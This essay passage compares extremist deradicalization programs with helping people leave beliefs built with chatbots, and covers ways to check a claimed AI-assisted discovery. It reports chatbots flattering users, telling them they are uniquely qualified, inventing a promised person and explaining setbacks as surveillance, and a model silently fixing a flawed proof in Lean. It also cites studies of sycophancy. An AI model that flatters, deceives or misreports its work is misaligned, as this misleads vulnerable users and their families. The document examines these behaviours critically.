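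Many programs settle for disengagement instead of deradicalization, so a man may complete one and still think his militant group was right. Rabasa, Pettyjohn and colleagues (2010) explain this choice in *Deradicalizing Islamist Extremists*, a study for the research organization RAND. Officials can watch what a released prisoner does but can't easily check what he believes, and prisoners have a motive to pretend. Christopher Boucek, who co-wrote the study, said in an interview on the Carnegie Endowment's website (2009) that such programs are best understood as "risk mitigation" and don't necessarily change anyone's beliefs. Muibu, Vasaturo and colleagues (2025) describe similar priorities today in *The use of psychological interventions in tertiary prevention programs*. But someone who stops fighting for practical reasons may start again when his circumstances change.

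Rabasa and colleagues describe three kinds of ties that keep people in a group: attachment to other members, the risk of losing money or being punished for leaving, and belief in the cause. Debate mainly addresses belief. The table lists the programs roughly in order of how much they relied on debate.

| Program | Main methods | Comparison group | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen, from 2002 | Religious debate | None | 364 people released; some reportedly died fighting in Iraq or in attacks in Yemen |
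| Saudi Arabia, figures to 2009 | Religious counseling, money, jobs, family involvement | None | Fewer than 5% of those released rearrested |
| US-run prisons in Iraq, 2007–2008 | Schooling, job training, religion classes, family visits | None | About 100 rearrested out of roughly 10,000 released |
| Sri Lanka, after 2009 | Classes, counseling, mentors | 111 detainees in a minimal version; 144 Tamils who had not fought | Support for violence fell more than in the minimal version, and was lower than among the other Tamils |

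### Yemen's debates

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Yemen's government detained many suspected sympathizers of terrorist groups, some of whom had broken no law. In September 2002, a judge named Hamoud al-Hitar and three other clerics met a first group of five detainees, who accused them of working for the regime. Al-Hitar proposed that each side try to convince the other, and that whichever side was wrong admit it. They also agreed to treat one another with respect.

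The detainees argued that Yemen was not an Islamic state. Al-Hitar gave them copies of the constitution and the penal code and promised that the government would amend any law they could show was against Islam, but they found none. When they defended killing non-Muslims, he replied that a visa is a promise of protection, so attacking a foreign visitor breaks that promise.

Al-Hitar debated the detainees directly, under better conditions than most families manage, since he answered their own reasons and risked having to concede. But the detainees had to sign a renunciation of their earlier beliefs before they could go home. If nearly all of them would have signed regardless of what they believed, their signatures are almost no evidence that the debate worked.

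Many graduates may also have had little to renounce. Willems (2004) reported in *100 more “reformed” Al Qaeda sympathizers released* that none of the graduates in one group had faced criminal charges. Nasser al-Bahri, a former bodyguard of Osama bin Laden who went through the program, said that it involved no long or complex dialogue.

Rabasa and colleagues conclude that the program failed to change participants' worldview, and they point to al-Qaeda's later revival in Yemen. That revival is weak evidence about the 364 graduates, because it also involved younger militants and others who had fled Saudi Arabia. Al-Hitar denied that graduates had returned to extremism. His sessions dealt only with violence inside Yemen, and he told a reporter that resistance in Iraq was legitimate, so a graduate who went to fight there might have accepted everything al-Hitar had argued.

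### Religious counseling in Saudi Arabia and Iraq

Saudi Arabia combined debate with extensive practical help. At the first meeting, the clerics only listened while the detainee explained what he had done and why. Later they discussed his religious justification and taught him the state's interpretation of Islam, sometimes in a six-week course with an exam at the end. Officials stopped inviting clerics who lectured, and if a detainee and a cleric did not get along, another cleric took over.

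The government paid a salary to families who had lost their breadwinner. After detainees were released, it helped them with jobs, housing and the cost of getting married, and their relatives shared responsibility for their behavior. When a detainee got leave to attend a wedding or funeral, three relatives had to guarantee his return. No detainee used the leave to escape.

The program provided many kinds of help at once, so nobody can tell how much the religious discussions contributed. Selection also accounts for much of the low rearrest rate. The authorities had released 231 of the 3,033 participants in the prison program, or about one in 13, after staff judged their change of heart sincere. People who had committed violence inside the kingdom were not eligible for release. The rearrest figure also leaves out the 123 men who had returned from the US prison at Guantanamo Bay. By November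 2009, 26 of them (21%) were wanted, dead or in custody for security offenses.

Religious classes in US-run prisons in Iraq may have backfired. Under Major General John Gardner, who ran the prisons until 2007, the classes made some detainees so angry that they rioted. But the prisons were overcrowded and riots were common. Some teachers were also accused of being extremists who used the classes to win recruits. If so, the classes may have radicalized detainees by persuading them, rather than hardening them by arguing against their beliefs.

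Gardner's successor, Douglas Stone, separated the most committed prisoners from the rest and added job training, a school and family visits. He kept a class on Islam. But most of the detainees had fought for money, local grievances or nationalism, and the program excluded those considered jihadists. Its low rearrest figure is therefore weak evidence of whether such programs change extremist beliefs.

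### Mentors and trades in Sri Lanka

The best comparison comes from Sri Lanka, where the Tamil Tigers fought for a separate state until the army defeated them in 2009. The government then put about 12,000 people through what it called rehabilitation. According to Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work*, detainees could study subjects from mathematics to motor mechanics. They received counseling, and successful Tamils, including businesspeople, athletes and film stars, mentored them.

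Webber and colleagues (2018), in *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists*, surveyed 490 detainees in the full program and 111 in a minimal version, once at the start of a year and again at the end. Five questions measured support for violent extremism, and 11 measured feelings of shame, humiliation and insignificance. Support for extremism fell more among detainees in the full program. The researchers think the program worked by giving people another way to feel that their lives mattered. In a second survey, 179 former members who had been released were less extreme than 144 Tamils who had taken no part in the fighting.

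*Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka's Post-war 'Rehabilitation' Program*, a critique on the Tamil website Sangam, gives strong reasons for doubt. Staff from the detention centers were present when detainees answered the questions. United Nations investigators identified eight centers where abuses such as torture took place. A prisoner there might learn over a year which answers were safe. After release, many people had to report regularly to the authorities, which gave them more reason than their neighbors to hide any sympathy for the Tigers. Many detainees had barely belonged to the Tigers, and by the government's own count only 1,351 had been leaders or extensively involved in the group's operations.

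XCEPT (2022), in a review of prison programs, accepts that there is good evidence of success in Sri Lanka but warns that the approach may not work elsewhere, because it followed the Tigers' total defeat in the war. A detainee can give up on a separate state because it has become impossible, whatever his mentor tells him.

### Exit programs in Europe

Programs in Germany and Scandinavia have mostly worked with far-right extremists outside prison. Hiiraan Online's *Can you turn a terrorist back into a citizen?* traces many of them to a 1997 book by the Norwegian researcher Tore Bjørgo, which described how neo-Nazis find the strength to leave their past behind. These programs are for people who want to change their lives, and one of the best known is Exit-Germany in Berlin.

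Success in these programs is hard to interpret because someone who asks for help with leaving has already begun to leave. A fair test would compare participants with similar people who wanted to leave but had no program to join, and nobody seems to have run one. In 2010, Rabasa and colleagues asked European governments to assess participants at the start and let outsiders evaluate the results. A more recent study of European and North American programs, *Why do we not have successful deradicalisation programmes?*, is still about how hard it is to measure success.

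### Why people say they left

Most extremists who leave do so without a prison cleric's help, so their own accounts are useful. In *Why They Leave*, Altier, Boyle and colleagues (2017) analyzed 87 autobiographical accounts by former members of terrorist groups. They distinguished push factors, which drive a person out, from pull factors, which attract them to something else, such as a job. Push factors played a large role more often than pull factors did. According to Peace Science Digest's *Reasons for Leaving Terrorist Organizations*, the most prominent push factors were disillusionment with the group's strategy, its leaders, its other members or the person's daily tasks, and to some extent burnout, but not loss of faith in the ideology.

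*Suburban Bliss or Disillusionment* similarly reports that most of 27 people who left ISIS did so because they thought the group used excessive violence and they could not cope with the effects. Only a minority left because of opportunities elsewhere or events at home. Such pull factors seem to matter more in Kenney and Chernov Hwang's research on British and Indonesian Islamists, which Peace Science Digest also summarizes. In both countries, other social networks, education and jobs helped draw people away, usually after disagreements had grown over time.

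*Violent Extremism in America* (Brown and Helmus, 2021), a RAND report, draws on interviews with 36 former extremists, relatives and friends about 32 cases, 24 involving white supremacists and eight involving Islamists. Disillusionment or burnout played a part in 15 cases. One man began to be bothered by the hypocrisy of marching against immigrants for bringing drugs into the country while he and his fellow marchers were using illegal drugs. In 22 cases, someone else helped the person leave, and 11 cases involved formal help from police, nonprofit groups or religious workers. Successful help tended to include kindness, contact with different kinds of people, and financial or domestic stability. The report does not separately count changes of doctrine or finding work.

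In 19 of the 32 cases, people described failed attempts to help. Brown and Helmus write that heavy-handed attempts "often backfired, encouraging further extremism." Most of the failures involved relatives, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Domestic Radicalization and Deradicalization* (2022). This closely resembles what people report about arguing with chatbot users. But the interviews covered only people who had become extremists, which is a serious limitation because a teenager whose parents talked him out of extremism in the first month would not appear. Relatives may also account for most failures because they try most often. And "heavy-handed" covers punishment by police as well as argument at home, so the finding doesn't show that giving reasons caused the harm.

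### What the reviews can establish

*Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Tertiary Prevention Programs* covers programs for people already involved in extremism. Among 11,836 studies published up to 2019, the reviewers found 17 with sufficiently sound evaluations. On average, efforts to change beliefs were harder to carry out and less effective than efforts to help people disengage and rejoin society. The studies reported success more often for education, job training and social activities than for religious instruction or online challenges to an ideology. A check of studies from 2020 to 2024 led to largely the same conclusions.

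The reviewers warn that the 17 studies have substantial weaknesses. Their comparison of methods is also partly a comparison of goals, since changing beliefs is harder than keeping people out of violence. A program that aims to change beliefs might fall short of that goal more often and still prevent as much violence. A fair comparison of methods would give similar prisoners either debate or job training and measure the same outcomes in both groups.

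Horgan and Braddock (2010), in *Rehabilitating the Terrorists?*, found no consensus on what counts as reforming a terrorist. Governments usually report recidivism, the share of people who return to crime or violence. But if five of every hundred graduates are back in prison within a few years, and the same share of similar prisoners would have returned without the program, it hasn't reduced recidivism. The rate also misses anyone the police haven't caught, and it counts people who keep their extremist beliefs but don't reoffend as successes.

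So the results of these programs don't show that debate is useless. They are even weaker evidence about whether debate entrenches beliefs, because a rearrest rate can't measure that.

### The case for debating doctrine

Rabasa and colleagues make the best argument for including debate. Someone who believes that God requires him to fight may be tired of fighting and disgusted with his commander, yet still feel that leaving would be a sin. He needs a religious reason to stop, from someone whose judgment he respects. An article published by the Association for Psychological Science calls this respect "epistemic authority" and describes programs that use Islamic scholars for that reason.

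Events in Egypt support the idea that it matters who makes the argument. In the 1990s the government gave imprisoned members of the militant group al-Gama'a al-Islamiyya religious books and sent mainstream scholars to reason with them, but this did not change their views at the time. In 1997 the group's own imprisoned leaders announced an end to attacks. The government later let these leaders travel between prisons to persuade their followers, and paid to publish their books rejecting the group's old doctrine. In 2003 it released thousands of members who supported the new position.

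Members of that group then helped win over a second group, Egyptian Islamic Jihad. Its leading thinker, Sayyid Imam al-Sharif, wrote a book against the ideology he had helped create. The whole organization accepted the revisions, except for those who had joined al-Qaeda. Rabasa and colleagues report few known cases of members returning to violence.

These followers heard arguments against their doctrine and did not, as far as anyone can tell, become more committed to it. But the state had already defeated both groups, and prisoners who accepted the new doctrine could hope for release. *Terrorist de-radicalization shows promise, comprehensive study finds* (2010) reports that programs generally work best once the militants have lost political momentum. The leaders of al-Gama'a al-Islamiyya had also stopped fighting before they began persuading their followers. The new doctrine may have mainly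 helped people accept a decision that defeat had already forced on them.

### A chatbot in place of a group

People often stay in an extremist group for their friends, which may be why doctrine seems to matter so little when they leave. A person with a co-built belief has no fellow members, so the content of the belief may matter more in keeping them attached to it. The article on epistemic authority gives a small example of content persuading someone without a group. A counterterrorism worker in Singapore who analyzed al-Qaeda videos said that they often convinced her and that she had to go to Muslim clerics for an antidote. She seems to have needed counterarguments, and she trusted the people who gave them.

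Disillusionment with the chatbot could still play a part. Micky Small waited on a beach for someone ChatGPT had invented, and a broken promise like that is hard to overlook. Rabasa and colleagues recommend approaching militants soon after a shock such as an arrest, because it can open their minds but can also strengthen their commitment if nobody uses the opportunity. When the agencies failed to answer Brooks's warnings, ChatGPT was immediately available to suggest surveillance as the reason. A relative who hopes to discuss a setback may have only minutes before the chatbot explains it away.

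Disengagement may also be a sensible first goal. A wife could ask her husband to stop spending their savings on his discovery, or to take a week off from discussing it with the chatbot, without asking him to agree that it is false. The chatbot would not be giving him rebuttals that week, so an argument made then might have a more lasting effect. But unlike a militant who has broken with his group, he could go back to the chatbot in seconds without anyone knowing.

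Webber and colleagues' results suggest asking what the person would have left without the belief. Brooks thought he was protecting banks and governments from disaster, and his ordinary job could hardly have felt as important. Finding other work that makes someone feel useful might make the belief easier to give up, but nobody seems to have tested this with chatbot users.

Families should also be careful about demanding a renunciation. Yemen's detainees had to sign one before they could go home. If a wife tells her husband he can move back in once he admits his theory is nonsense, he has the same incentive to say so, and he may then continue the chats in private. Brooks was already playing the matter down around his brother while he kept working on it with ChatGPT.

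## Checking the belief against evidence from outside the conversation

The philosopher John Pollock used the word *defeater* for information that takes away someone's reason for believing something. Rebutting evidence counts against the belief itself, and undercutting evidence discredits the reason for it. In Pollock's best-known example of undercutting, a man thinks an object is red because it looks red, and then learns that a red light is shining on it. White objects also look red under a red light, so he can no longer judge the object's color by how it looks. The object may still be red, and he could find out by carrying it into daylight.

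A person who built a belief with a chatbot is in a similar position after learning that the chatbot praises almost everyone's ideas. Re-anchoring, which means checking the belief against evidence from outside the conversation, is like carrying the object outside.

### Setting the chatbot's replies aside

Imagine again someone who is 90% sure of a discovery, or odds of 9 to 1. Before the first chat, she would have put the odds at 1 to 1,000, and the chatbot's replies have since multiplied them by 9,000. If she treats each supportive reply as 1.5 times as likely when the discovery is real as when it isn't, 22 or 23 replies are enough to raise her odds that much.

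Now suppose an outside test gives a result that is ten times as likely if the discovery is false as if it is true (a likelihood ratio of 0.1). The table compares the effect of this result with the effect of her no longer counting the replies as evidence. All the numbers are invented.

| What changes | Odds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| The outside test goes against the discovery | 0.9 to 1 | 47% |
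| She gives the chatbot's replies no weight | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Both | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |

The test result is good evidence, but it has to outweigh everything the chatbot told her. She would need about four such results to doubt the theory as much as she would if she discounted the chatbot's replies. A critic who argues only about the theory faces the same difficulty.

But she has to accept that the replies carry no weight. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that they deserve all the weight she gave them, her confidence falls only to about 45%. If she thinks the chance is 10%, it falls to 9%. She may also have forgotten how unlikely the hunch once seemed, or she may keep the chatbot's explanations after she stops trusting its praise, as the students in Anderson and colleagues' study kept theirs.

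Discounting the replies also means distrusting her own judgment, since she read them and found them convincing. Philosophers call information about the reliability of one's own thinking *higher-order evidence*. A common example is a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach a distant airport, then learns that the cockpit air is thin enough to impair people's reasoning without their noticing. David Christensen argues that someone in this position should set their reasoning aside, even if it is correct. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and others doubt that such evidence always makes a well-reasoned belief unjustified.

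For co-built beliefs, this dispute matters most in the rare case where the discovery is real, since a discoverer with a flattering chatbot would get the same warning as everyone else. But on either view, it is sensible for the pilot to ask someone on the ground to redo the calculation, and a discoverer can look for a similar check.

### Real discoveries by AI

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, published in 2025 by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, sets out a series of checks for people who think they have made a breakthrough with a chatbot. One reader commented that language models can't produce or verify novel ideas. Relatives may want to say the same, because they then wouldn't have to look at the theory.

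That objection is now a bad one. Willison (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI used an unreleased model to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A believer can find these results in a minute and may conclude that the relative knows little about AI.

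The results do make a discovery with a chatbot more plausible, but they don't make a flattering chatbot's praise any better as evidence. If the imaginary woman raises her starting odds tenfold, to 1 in 100, and sets the chatbot's replies aside, her estimate is about 1% instead of 0.1%, so the discovery is still very unlikely.

They also came with something other people could check. Alpöge's proof was in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof, and other mathematicians rushed to check it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says that "without the verifier, 'an AI said so' is not mathematics." In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code, according to Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It later retracted three papers, none of them with Lean code, because of a sign error.

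The same principle applies outside mathematics. In Anthropic's *vibe physics*, a physicist describes supervising the company's model Claude through a research calculation he understood well enough to spot Claude's mistakes. Brooks couldn't spot the chatbot's mistakes in chronoarithmics. His brother could have granted that chatbots make discoveries and asked how anyone would know whether chronoarithmics was one.

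### A fresh chat or a different model

The quickest of eggsyntax's checks takes a few minutes. The person opens a new account, or turns off all memory and personalization, and gives a leading model a document describing the theory. Using a suggested prompt that doesn't reveal whose theory it is, they ask whether the work is valid and new, whether the mathematics contains errors, and whether this is real research or a case of someone fooling themselves. Before reading the answer, they decide how much weight to give it.

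The wording of the question can change the answer, as Brooks found with Gemini. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) gave 14 models more than 42,000 factual questions and added a wrong answer, introduced in 21 ways. Average accuracy fell the most, from 57% to 28%, when the prompt read "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" The next largest drop, 16 percentage points, came from attributing the answer to an expert in the field. It made little difference whether users claimed to be experts.

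Someone describing a co-built belief might naturally write about what "we" have discovered. But the models may have taken "we" as an invitation to continue a scenario, which would exaggerate the word's effect. Seo and colleagues also tested freely downloadable models with single short questions, so their figures don't show what would happen with a long document or a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations.

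In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026), four commercial models adopted a wrong answer more often when the user believed it than when a neutral third party did. *BASIL* (2025) reports a similar pattern. A credible source influenced the four models more than the user did, but most of them were nearly as likely to accept a user's report that a lookup tool had returned the answer as they were to accept the tool's own output.

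Removing the author's name is therefore not enough. Phrases such as "confirmed by simulation" or "reviewed by an expert" may influence the model more than the author's identity does. Telling the model that the user will never see its answer probably won't help either, since Shapira and colleagues found that this made little difference.

The wording of a prompt also affects how often a model agrees. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with 93% of positions on certain topics when the prompt sounded like a casual chat with a friend, 5% when it was neutral and 2% when it asked for an expert's view. *SWAY* (2026) describes research in which statements, especially in the first person, drew much more sycophancy than questions. An author's prestige may have less effect. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), one model gave manuscripts an average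 score of 7.44 with prestigious authors, 7.38 with less prestigious ones and 7.43 with no names. A second model's scores varied just as little.

A model can also be too hard to persuade. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, Sonnet 5 adopted it 98% of the time, but Opus 5 did so only 27% of the time, even though the suggestion was correct in half of the cases. If a model would reject almost any unfamiliar theory, its rejection is weak evidence against the theory, because it would probably reject a real discovery too.

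Using a different company's model doesn't guarantee an independent opinion, since developers train their models in similar ways. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers compared pairs of papers on the same subject and favored the AI-written one in 66% of pairs and the human-written one in 26%, though some of the AI-written papers may have been better. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found the opposite bias. AI markers gave AI-written physics essays lower marks than human-written ones, while human markers gave the two groups almost identical average marks.

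A chatbot's polished write-up can help or harm a theory, and which it will do is hard to predict. One way to test this is to have a friend invent a worthless theory, have a chatbot write it up in the same style, and submit it to the same model with the same prompt. If the model gives that theory a favorable review too, its favorable review of the original is weak evidence that the original is right.

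Even a fairly good check can't do much to confirm an unlikely discovery. If a model approves 80% of real discoveries and 20% of false ones, its approval multiplies the odds that a discovery is real by four. Someone who disregards the old chatbot's replies and puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 should then raise it to only 1 in 250. Approval from a second model that makes the same mistakes adds no further evidence. A rejection divides the odds by four, so someone who still counts the old replies as evidence and is 90% confident should drop only to 69%.

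eggsyntax warns against taking a critical answer back to the original chatbot, which may explain it away. A long discussion with the new chatbot carries a similar risk, since it may start to agree once it has seen what the person wants.

### A prediction, some code or an expert

For a theory about the physical world, eggsyntax considers an experiment more important than a second chatbot's opinion. The person writes down a specific numerical prediction and designs an experiment that could prove it wrong. Before starting, they publish the prediction, the design, and a plan for analyzing the data. As in therapy for delusions, agreeing beforehand on what a result would mean makes the result harder to explain away.

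Many theories fail before any experiment because their terms are too vague to predict anything. A commenter objected that plenty of good science, such as observational studies or building new equipment, doesn't start with a hypothesis. eggsyntax agreed with much of this but worried that people with false breakthroughs would decide their own theories were exempt. The commenter suggested comparing the theory with existing data and the best current explanation, which a person can often do without a laboratory.

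Running code may not be an outside test if the same chatbot wrote the program. Code that compiles and prints "encryption broken" might already contain the answer, or simulate weak encryption that no bank uses. A friend of Brooks could have given his program a string of random characters with no message in it. If the program still reported success, its earlier successes would have been no evidence that it could break encryption.

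Code from a chatbot can also damage a computer. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the Xena Project blog, tested 13 million lines of AI-generated code from Anthropic in a sandbox (an isolated part of the machine) because such code could in theory delete all his files.

An expert can find mistakes that a layperson would miss, but scientists now receive so many claimed breakthroughs that they probably won't reply, whether or not the theory is right. Even serious work takes time to judge. Just after an OpenAI proof improved on Yuen's 2016 theorem, he wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumed the proof was correct, partly because of a reported Lean version, but would need time to digest it.

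eggsyntax recommends sending experts the shortest and clearest version of the hypothesis, along with any test results, and leaving out claims about its importance. Another commenter suggested asking what to do next, which is easier to answer than whether a whole theory is true. A relative could also ask the person to explain the best existing work on the problem. Someone who can't do this may still be right, but has probably not checked whether others have already solved the problem or ruled out the solution.

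A short dismissal from an expert may have little effect on someone who expects experts to scoff. Naming a specific error is more useful because the person can check it. If line 12 of a proof divides by zero, it does so whatever the expert's motives for pointing it out.

### A proof checker

A theory in pure mathematics needs no experiment, and Lean can check its proof. Someone translates the theorem and proof into Lean code, and a small program called the kernel verifies that each step follows. Until recently this was too much work for most people. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) estimates that translating OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper by hand would have taken 132,800 hours. OpenAI verified the proof in 17 hours. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can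 follow.

However, the code may prove something other than what its author claims. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Xena Project shows a version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, but a similar mistake could replace a hard theorem with an easy one.

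More experienced users have this problem too. In about 38 of OpenAI's 290 papers with Lean code, the code doesn't state the main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to settle a question open since 1960, but its code proves only a lesser result from the same paper. The website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* checked its own 26 Lean files. Six different kernels accepted all of them, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

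With a theory like chronoarithmics, a chatbot could define a "changing number" as any quantity that depends on time, such as the temperature outside. It could then prove that two changing numbers can be equal at noon and different at midnight. Lean would accept the proof, and the user might say that a computer had verified the theory. The theorem would be true but have no bearing on encryption.

Lean also can't show that the person's own argument was sound. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a ChatGPT model a flawed proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x is 0. When they asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. A user who saw only that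 the code compiled could believe that Lean had verified the original argument.

Bugs in Lean itself are a smaller concern. AI agents have become good at finding them, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that people can use to recheck a proof. Breitner has not seen an AI agent exploit such a bug unless someone told it to.

A person without mathematical training will therefore need help, mainly with reading the statement. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor stress in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a Lean certificate shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. According to the Xena Project, a Lean expert can usually tell easily whether the code matches the claim, although some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. An expert with no time to read a 60-page theory might agree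 to look at ten lines of Lean.

### Beliefs with no available test

Some co-built beliefs make no prediction and have no proof. NPR describes a man called Dex, whose marriage ended after his wife said she had begun communicating with spirits through ChatGPT. If the spirits claimed to know hidden facts, a friend could test the belief by sealing a word in an envelope and asking them to name it. But if they offered only comfort and advice, no result would count against the belief.

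It may still be possible to test the chatbot as a channel. Dex's wife could have opened a fresh account and asked for a message from a great-grandmother she had made up. If ChatGPT had supplied a warm, detailed message anyway, she would have learned that such messages appear whether or not there is a spirit behind them, which means their likelihood ratio is 1. This test would undercut the messages as evidence without attacking her belief in spirits, which she may have held for years before using ChatGPT.

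A similar test could help someone who believes their conversations have awakened a chatbot. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI could be conscious, and no relative can settle that question. But the person could check whether the chatbot, on a new account, produces the same story of awakening after a stranger sends it a few suggestive messages. If it does, the story is poor evidence that the person's conversations made this chatbot conscious.

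Either person could still explain the result away by saying that the spirit played along with an invented name, or that the conscious chatbot hid from strangers. So it is worth asking them beforehand what they think will happen.

### Who chooses the check

A skeptic could reply that all of this is still arguing, because someone who suggests a test obviously has doubts and can choose one that the theory is bound to fail. The commenter who criticized eggsyntax's scientific standards similarly said that readers might feel these standards "were just there to try to win an argument". Those readers might then resist the test as they would direct debate.

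The objection is partly right. Proposing a check does express doubt, and asking a fresh chatbot for criticism starts a direct debate with the chatbot instead of the relative. But a fair check also produces a result that the relative doesn't control. If a sister asks her brother to decode a message she has encrypted with a standard method, she could turn out to be wrong. If she demands that he publish in a leading journal by Christmas, he would probably fail even if his discovery were real, so they would learn almost nothing from the failure.

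She could instead ask him to choose the check, and help him make sure a false theory would fail it. Like al-Hitar with Yemen's detainees, she could promise to admit it if she was wrong. She would have to mean it, and say which result would persuade her that the discovery was real.

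## Family, friends and people who have been through it

A co-built belief can also weaken without anyone testing it or arguing against it. Other people can provide the company that the chatbot had replaced and make it less humiliating to be wrong. They can also show the believer that the chatbot has sent the same "unique" messages to strangers. The evidence that other people help in these ways comes mostly from accounts by people who have given up such beliefs.

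### The same messages to someone else

Chad Nicholls, an Ohio father of four with a background in coding, asked ChatGPT for parenting advice in spring 2025. The conversation moved on to his childhood trauma, and he felt he was healing for the first time. According to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, ChatGPT told him that he was teaching it empathy and had discovered a new way to train AI. He spent six months and a lot of money trying to build a free therapy chatbot, and withdrew from his family. Harrison Dupré reports in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* that, at the worst point, Nicholls was talking to ChatGPT from 6 a.m. to 2 a.m.

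Then Nicholls saw a television report about Allan Brooks. Nicholls's project, unlike Brooks's, had nothing to do with encryption, but ChatGPT had described both men as uniquely qualified to make a discovery, with a duty to protect others. Nicholls was struck by the similarity and wrote to Brooks, who added him to a support group that Nicholls now helps moderate.

The report was undercutting evidence. It gave Nicholls less reason to trust ChatGPT's praise, though it contained no argument against his project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he was 90% sure of his discovery after ChatGPT called him uniquely qualified. If he thought ChatGPT would say this to every real discoverer but to only one in 100 other users, the message would have multiplied his odds of being right by 100. If he then learned that half of the other users in such conversations get the same message, he should have multiplied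 his odds by only two. Correcting for this would divide his odds by 50, from 9:1 to 0.18:1, and lower his confidence to about 15%.

One televised case can't show that the message is so common, because journalists can choose from hundreds of millions of users. But Nicholls already had reason to doubt his project because his therapy chatbot failed whenever he tested it, and he had repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether the project was real. Brooks's story gave him an explanation for the failures.

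Other people draw the opposite conclusion from Brooks's story. He told Harrison Dupré that he gets emails from people like Nicholls, but just as many from people who insist that he was never delusional and had been onto something. If they trust what a chatbot has told them about their own discovery, they may see Brooks as a fellow discoverer who gave up too soon.

### How the support group works

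The Human Line Project runs the Spiral Support Group on Discord. Etienne Brisson, a young businessman from Quebec, started the project in spring 2025 after his uncle came to believe that an AI companion called AlisS could love him.

At first the group was easy to join. Some people who were still deep in a spiral posted long, often AI-generated messages about their beliefs, or argued that those beliefs were true. Moderators now meet applicants by video call before letting them in. New members write an introduction explaining why they came, and can read everyone else's. Some read for days without posting, or listen to a meeting with their camera and microphone off. Brooks says it helps people to hear how much their stories have in common. Exit counselors bring in former cult members for a similar purpose.

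Families have a separate channel. People who have recently left a spiral often want to discuss their theory or their chatbot in detail, which can be painful for someone whose wife still believes in her own. Dex, the moderator whose marriage ended after his wife began communicating with spirits through ChatGPT, told NPR that the hardest cases are people who still speak of their bot with reverence. But most channels and one weekly video call are open to everyone. James, who once tried to free ChatGPT, finds it useful to hear from relatives because they show him where he might have ended up.

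Some people join half convinced, go back to the chatbot, and return to the group within days. When this happens, the moderators contact them to make sure they know they are welcome. According to The Hustle, members are online at all hours, so someone tempted to open the chatbot at night can talk to a person instead.

The group had nearly 200 members in late 2025. In 2026 CBS News counted more than 300, including those in a group for friends and relatives, and The Hustle later reported about 400, with around 20 people attending meetings each week. These figures include relatives as well as former believers, so they don't show how many people the group has helped give up a belief.

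Members can admit a mistake to people who have made a similar one. Brisson thinks people resist seeing that a chatbot has manipulated them because it is humiliating. "Stupid" is one of the words on Yang and colleagues' poster about the moment a spiral breaks. Ordinary friends can help too. James texted his friends the newspaper article about Brooks, and they replied with messages like "Oh, sorry, man." He had already recognized himself in the article, so their sympathy didn't change his mind, but it probably made the truth easier to live with.

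The support may matter most at this later stage. The Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes Jim, an English sign-maker who became convinced that xAI's chatbot Grok was alive. He had recovered from a psychotic episode by the time he spoke to Brisson, but the call was still a turning point. He had wondered for weeks whether his troubled past explained what happened, and on the call he learned of hundreds of similar cases.

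Giving up the belief may not end the attachment. Brisson says his uncle now understands that AlisS was not sentient but still seems to wish she had been. One participant in the chat-log study by Moore and colleagues told a chatbot, "you're just an AI", then excused its lies and complained that a true friend wouldn't leave after one fight.

### When the group succeeds

Brisson and Brooks say they have had the most success with people who had already begun to doubt. This is plausible. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, even someone who is 99% convinced is open to challenge to some degree. But people with doubts are also more likely to give up the belief without help, and the moderators screen applicants partly because people without doubts had disrupted the group. Most of their successes would therefore be among doubters even if the group made no difference.

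The organizers also find scientific delusions easier to disprove than spiritual ones. A test can show that a formula is wrong, but Brooks asks how anyone can tell a person that their religious belief is wrong. The beliefs that are easiest to test may be a minority. Among the 102 reports in which Morrin and colleagues found clear delusions, 16 involved a scientific or pseudoscientific discovery, while 47 involved a belief that an AI was conscious.

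Comparing messages might help more with spiritual beliefs, because it doesn't require anyone to disprove them. A woman who thinks a spirit has chosen her could read almost the same message in a stranger's chat. However, Brooks says that some people no longer need ChatGPT to sustain the belief, because "They see their delusion in everything." He also describes a third kind of delusion, in which the chatbot takes the user's side in a personal conflict. If a woman's conflict is with her husband, he is probably the wrong person to show her the stranger's chat.

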